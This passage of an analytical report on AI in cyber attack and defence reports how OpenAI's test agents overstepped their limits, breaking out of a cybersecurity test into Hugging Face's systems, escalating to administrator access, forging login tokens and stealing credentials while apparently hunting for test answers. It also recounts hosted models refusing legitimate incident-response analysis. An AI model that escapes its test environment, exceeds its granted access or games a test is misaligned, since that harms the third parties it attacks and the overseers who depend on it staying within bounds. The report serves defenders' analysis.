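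| 11 (Saturday) | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and gain administrator access |
| 12 | 3,892 | Agents explore the internal network |
| 13 (Monday) | 1,130 | Last action at 14:14 UTC, after the security team cuts network access |
| 16 | – | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20–21 | – | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents, then says so publicly |

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack. According to noze, these signals weren't given enough priority, so they weren't connected to one another while the agents were active.

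It is unclear how long people took to respond to the signals, because neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time of the first signal or the first human response. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. A signal from inside could therefore have gone unanswered for about two and a half days at most, and possibly for much less. Even a short delay gave the agents time for many actions. They averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour on 11 July, although most of their actions during the attack failed.

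Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. In its disclosure, the company doesn't say how long this used to take, or whether it took longer on weekends.

Alerting a person quickly isn't always enough to stop an intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network scanning, and staff traced it to agents taking the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and added new protections, and the cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It acknowledges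 that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

### The processing worker and its credentials

Hugging Face processes datasets that strangers upload, so the programs that read them, called workers, should have as little access to other systems as possible. These workers had too much access, because they held production credentials that an intruder could read and could get more from one of the cloud provider's internal services. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers.

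Hugging Face has fixed the flaws that let the agents in. According to noze, it has also blocked the workers' access to the cloud service that issued credentials. Blocking that access may matter more in the long run, because it limits what an intruder can gain from another unknown flaw. Other companies may have similar weaknesses. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that software for processing datasets gets almost no security scrutiny because teams treat it as plumbing.

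Least privilege stopped one agent that had obtained a worker machine's temporary credentials. The agent could read some information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for stored secrets and for a wider view of the cluster. Other agents got further because they found more powerful credentials.

The most damaging stolen credential was for an account that several systems shared. A setup error had put the account in the administrators' group, so the credential gave the agents access to several clusters. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens. Short-lived tokens normally limit what a thief can do, but the agents could use the key to make new, valid ones whenever they needed them. They then used a VPN key, left where they could read it, to reach 181 devices on the company's private network.

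noze argues that these ordinary mistakes contributed more to the attack than the software flaws did. An access review could have found the shared account with too many permissions. If Hugging Face had kept the signing key in a hardware security module, the agents couldn't have copied it, though they might still have got the module to sign tokens for them during the attack. Neither measure requires AI.

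### Triage by a language model

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry. Its disclosure says that this system surfaced the attack and that correlating its signals revealed the intrusion. But noze's summary of the later account says that detection failed during the attack because signals were not correlated. Both could be true if the system correlated the signals too late, or correlated some of them without alerting anyone.

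According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Thousands of weak signals can go unnoticed if each has to pass the same threshold. SANS recommends planting decoys such as fake credentials, which agents can't easily tell from real ones. The agents at Hugging Face tested credentials they had found, so they might well have tried a fake one.

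The case can't show how accurate the triage model is. The disclosure gives no false-positive rate or count of the other alerts the model was sorting that weekend. To measure accuracy, Hugging Face would also need to know how many earlier attacks the system had missed, which is difficult for any company to find out.

### Containment

After cutting network access, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials on a large scale among the measures that worked.

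OpenAI's investigation provides some outside evidence of this. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

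It is less clear whether AI helped to stop the attack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents". Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said a language model helped the company contain the attack very quickly, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. But Hugging Face's disclosure mentions language models only for detection and analysis, and describes no automatic containment.

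Automatically isolating a worker that behaves strangely would probably have been worth the risk of false alarms, because a false alarm would delay the processing of some datasets but leave the rest of the site running. But the worker would have had to be isolated early, since isolating one worker does little once an intruder has administrator credentials for several clusters.

### Checking public models and packages

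An intruder who alters a popular model on Hugging Face can harm everyone who downloads it. On 16 July, the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its own software packages and found them clean.

According to noze, the later account confirms that the agents had gained the ability to change source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published software matched the expected hashes. A matching hash is strong evidence that software published before the attack was not altered. For anything built during the attack, the company also needed the review to show that nobody had altered the source code or the build process.

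OpenAI's August report is hard to reconcile with part of Hugging Face's findings. It says that on 13 July agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered automatic tests. The change never became part of released software, so Hugging Face's review may have meant only that no unauthorised changes remained. The report also says that agents stored stolen material in public dataset repositories, so the finding about public datasets can't mean that the agents wrote nothing to the public site.

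Data theft is harder to rule out than tampering. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Its network records also showed no bulk copying from an internal database the agents had read, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove that nothing left the company. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

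### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but its disclosure doesn't report how often the agents made mistakes.

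According to SANS, the record contained the attacking agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. An analysis model could easily treat either as evidence of damage that never happened. SANS therefore considers it safer to rebuild machines from trusted copies than to rely on a reconstruction of the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt machines this way and also relied on a reconstruction.

According to noze's summary, the agents had encoded the data they sent out, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding the traffic revealed. A security team that revoked only the credentials found by the simple search could have left most of the stolen ones working.

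Hugging Face also had an unusually good record to work from. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article sponsored by a security vendor, explains that the company reconstructed the attack from its own logs and logs the agents had left on an outside machine. The reconstruction would have been less complete if an attacker had deleted the outside logs. The vendor had separately collected 510 files that the agents stored in two public repositories over about eight and a half hours. These files are independent evidence of only a small part of the attack.

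### Hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through their developers' commercial services. This required sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

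The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The model helped the team decode the agents' traffic and build software for examining their actions. Because it ran locally, the attack data, including stolen credentials, never left Hugging Face's systems. Jernite said the hosted models had also been slower and more expensive.

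The refusals weren't necessarily a malfunction, since an attacker could send a model the same code and ask the same question. A safeguard that let through everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would be easy to get around.

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines before they need it. That is easier for Hugging Face, whose business centres on such models, than for a small hospital without suitable hardware or staff. The hospital could have a security contractor run the model, but it would then have to trust the contractor with its logs.

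By 28 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme that gives verified defenders fewer refusals. This should help in future investigations that use OpenAI's models, but it doesn't change how Anthropic's models respond. Such programmes are most useful to teams that join before an attack. Even a verified team may want a local model, because sending an attack log to an outside service can expose working passwords and keys.

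### An attacker looking for test answers

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the intrusion from opposite sides and agree on the main events, which makes the public evidence stronger than a single company's account. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models. But none of these checks was an independent test of Hugging Face's defences. In July, noze noted that no outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later report supports many details of that account but does not measure how well Hugging Face's alerts or triage worked.

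The agents' goal may also have limited the damage more than the defences did. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulated the result. Their goal was to get answers to a test, and they had no apparent reason to delete data or sabotage models. A criminal with the same administrator access on the evening of 11 July could have tried both, and might have had until Monday before anyone cut the connection.

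## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents carried out the attack and language models helped the security team investigate it. Which side gains more depends partly on the measure. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists several measures, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how much inconvenience people accept to stay safe, such as remembering thirty passwords. If AI led to many more attacks that each did less damage, these measures would give different answers. Lohn also collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others.

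### Chismon's argument

In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that attackers can currently make freer use of AI. His post, which also introduced the five-factor framework for automating defensive actions, opens with a maxim from Halvar Flake, who researches software security. Flake holds that attackers' problems are all technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems". The argument, in Martin's account, runs as follows:

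1. Attackers can easily tell whether they have succeeded. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works or it doesn't, and malware contacts its operator or stays silent. Automated tools do well with such clear signals.
2. Defenders often have no such signal. A quiet month could mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.
3. An attack that fails may simply fail, but defenders work on live systems that their own mistakes can break.
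4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which takes time.
5. Automated defence will struggle to keep pace with automated attack, so AI-enabled attacks will probably increase.

Lohn's arguments for the attackers include two similar points, that defence has to be reliable and that it involves more bureaucracy. Lohn also gives arguments for the defenders, including that they design the network, can watch what happens on it, and may have time to react because attacks take time. Chismon's conclusion therefore depends on how much each of these points matters for a particular task.

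### Finding and repairing flaws before release

Some defensive work has as clear a test as an attack. Many security flaws let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, which often makes it crash. An automated system can find and repair such a flaw in four steps:

1. It runs the program on unusual inputs until one causes a crash.
2. A language model reads the code and proposes a change.
3. The system runs the same input again to check that the crash is gone.
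4. It runs the program's ordinary tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

All of this happens on a copy of the program, so a failed attempt harms nobody.

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' AI systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

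Google has used similar agents on real software. In 2025, its Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google said attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to exploit it. Another agent, CodeMender, writes fixes for flaws. By October 2025, it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it.

More recent models appear to find far more flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says the model found thousands of serious flaws. It also notes Anthropic's claim that Mythos can turn newly found flaws into working exploits, an ability that would also help attackers. In the UK, the NCSC's Project DROMOS uses leading models to search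 government code. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, though someone still has to confirm which are real.

Chismon's claim about unclear success is therefore too broad. It doesn't fit the repair of flaws that cause crashes, where the developer even has an advantage because it can search the code before anyone outside has seen it. The claim is a better fit for flaws that don't cause crashes. For example, if a payroll program lets the wrong employee read everyone's salaries, a tool can detect the mistake only if someone has specified who should have access.

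Better tools on both sides could also change what attackers do. A commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders can find flaws equally well, the advantage will move to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, and recruiting insiders.

### From a patch to a protected system

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers, spreading without human help, and argues from this case that very fast attacks are much older than current AI. However, WannaCry relied on the same flaw every time, so a single patch blocked its spread, whereas an AI agent can try another method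 if one fails.

Publishing a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. AI speeds up that comparison. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) warned that AI is greatly shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. Defenders can no longer wait weeks to install patches, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks*.

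Most measurements of how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them predate the strongest current models. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit flaws disclosed in 2023. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports that the NCSC judged in 2025 that the time had fallen to days and that AI could reduce it to hours. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet, such as VPN gateways.

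The table uses these figures to show how long a system stays exposed, from the first attacks on a flaw until the patch is installed.

| First attacks begin | Patch installed after 32 days | After 7 days | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days after release | 27 days | 2 days | None |
| 6 hours after release | About 32 days | About 7 days | None |

Faster attacks make the biggest relative difference to organisations that patch fairly promptly. An organisation that takes a week to patch goes from two days of exposure to almost seven, while one that takes 32 days was already exposed for most of that time. The slower organisation is still worse off if AI lets more attackers exploit more flaws during those weeks.

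AI can also make patching harder by finding so many flaws. If a company's technicians spend two hours testing each patch, 40 patches a month take 80 hours, about half of one person's time. At 120 patches, testing takes 240 hours, more than one person can do. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. That leaves little time to check whether a patch will break something, so following the advice safely requires automatic tests, a reliable way to undo a patch, or a supplier that does the work.

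### Acting on live systems

Chismon is right that defensive actions can do serious damage. In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took its online welfare and pensions services offline as a precaution after an attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that they were still offline five days later, although payments continued. The response therefore caused much of the disruption the public could see. The shutdown may still have been the right choice if it prevented something worse.

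In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs proposes that organisations approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, so that a person doesn't have to weigh every action separately. Each system would have a named owner, ordinary software would check each action against fixed rules, and staff would already have tested how to undo the action. A manager would weigh each class once and be accountable for it afterwards.

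Defenders can also test a risky change on a copy of the system, which gives them some of the clear feedback that attackers get. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security told the same publication that her company had combined a testing tool with an AI coding agent and reduced an organisation's critical flaws from ten to none in four runs. That is one demonstration by a company that sells such tools. A copy rarely includes everything that depends on the real system, so changes with wide effects, such as a firewall rule for a whole hospital, remain risky. Krell too would keep human approval for those changes.

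Krell concludes that the delay is mostly a governance problem, which organisations can reduce. This is close to a political problem in the sense of Flake's maxim, though political problems can take longer to solve than technical ones. To approve an action in advance, a company has to know what it owns and who is responsible for it, and many don't.

### The constraints on attackers

Attackers can't safely leave an agent unsupervised either. Krell points out that an agent may scan the wrong target, contact a victim or leave evidence that identifies its operator, who can then go to prison. A defender whose firewall change breaks a VPN usually faces, at worst, disciplinary action or a lawsuit. In July, OpenAI's agents strayed far from what their operator intended.

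This constraint affects some attackers less than others. Lohn notes that criminals often work from countries that protect them from foreign prosecution, and a state's own hackers have even less to fear from the courts. The attacks that the NCSC described in November were noisy and easy to detect, which suggests that the attackers weren't trying very hard to hide. Attackers don't need to hide if enough victims never check their logs. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

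Attackers also get incomplete feedback. A working exploit shows that the attacker got in, but not whether a security team is watching. Defenders can make this feedback worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends error messages that reveal nothing an agent could use to plan its next step, and fake credentials in places no legitimate user would go. An agent that finds the fake credentials may count this as progress while it raises an alarm and uses up its budget.

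### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built harder test networks after two models completed its 32-step simulated intrusion in April 2026. In December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports results on the hardest network, Zero Energy. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network had separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its machines ran software to block malicious activity, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route for an attacker.

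The models' only instruction was to take control of the research systems by recovering a hash of the main administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested these hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
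|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in only 12 runs, so its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, but even that would be high against a network built to resist attack. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000.

No person or AI watched the alerts or responded to them, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have beaten active defenders. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes. A setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying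 that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace a security team. However, the models could do better with a larger budget or a skilled person guiding them.

A security team that works around the clock has a fair amount of time to notice something during the median run of 15.4 hours, but a company where nobody checks alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning has almost none.

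Defenders can use the same ability. A company could spend a few hundred dollars to have a model attack a copy of its network, then close the routes the model finds. The attack would be quick and cheap to automate, but Chismon's argument applies to the repairs, which might mean changing systems that people depend on.

### Attacks since June 2026

In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. By September, according to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have been ahead that summer, or attackers may not yet have adopted the tools, or victims may not have noticed the intrusions.

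The NCSC's annual figures also show no surge in serious attacks. It helped with 337 incidents in the 12 months to the end of August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figures in the previous year's review were 429 and 204. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, serious attacks became less common while AI models improved rapidly.

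On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent frameworks built for authorised security testing, such as Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used Artex against the European Commission in October. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks, though legitimate testers may operate some of them.

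These attacks mostly exploited leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and best practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Even a record number of software patches would have done little to stop them, because a patch can't fix a customer's leaked password. AI has so far helped defenders most with flaws in code, while these attackers used it to search for ordinary mistakes. To correct those mistakes, someone often has to find the owner of a forgotten server and persuade them to change it.

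It is often unclear how much AI contributed to a particular attack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was AI-enabled, citing its speed and nature, but he didn't describe how the attackers had used AI. Downing Street said only that these features "suggested" it. Speed alone doesn't show that AI was involved, as MalwareTech's example of WannaCry illustrates.

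In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that the Zero Energy test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh expects open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw from attackers, to reach similar ability during 2027. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

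This assessment is more worrying than the evidence from September would have supported. It partly confirms Chismon's prediction that attacks would increase, but it doesn't show that slow automated defence caused the increase, and many of the victims could have protected themselves without AI.

### Which tasks and which organisations benefit

The balance differs from one task to another. The table gives a judgement for each as of December 2026.

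| Task | Who gains more from AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws before release | Defenders | They can search first, and many repairs have a clear test |
| Installing patches on live systems | Attackers | An exploit needs no approval, while a patch may need testing |
| Searching for leaked passwords and exposed servers | Whoever searches first, currently often attackers | Many owners don't know what they have exposed |
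| Investigating alerts | Defenders, if they keep good logs | AI saves analysts time, and current attack tools are noisy |
| Stopping an intruder with small, reversible actions | Roughly even | People can approve the actions in advance |
| Changing or shutting down essential systems | Attackers | A mistake can cause the same damage as an attack |

Large software and cloud companies have the most to gain. They own the code, can access the strongest models, and can often update their services without waiting for each customer. A small firm that keeps its mail and files with such a company benefits from those updates even if it employs no security staff. It still has to protect its own passwords and settings, which frameworks such as Artex look for.

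A bank with a permanent security team is in a reasonable position if it can act on what it finds. The Zero Energy result suggests that relying on a well-designed network alone is risky, but such a team has a good chance of interrupting an intrusion that takes 15 hours. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may be worse off than before. They can receive hundreds of accurate AI-generated reports of flaws, and attackers may find the same flaws before the volunteers have fixed them.

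Organisations with old equipment are likely to lose the most. Hospitals and energy companies may depend on machines that their makers no longer patch, so a model that finds more flaws in them mainly helps attackers. In 2025, the NCSC considered it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. It advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
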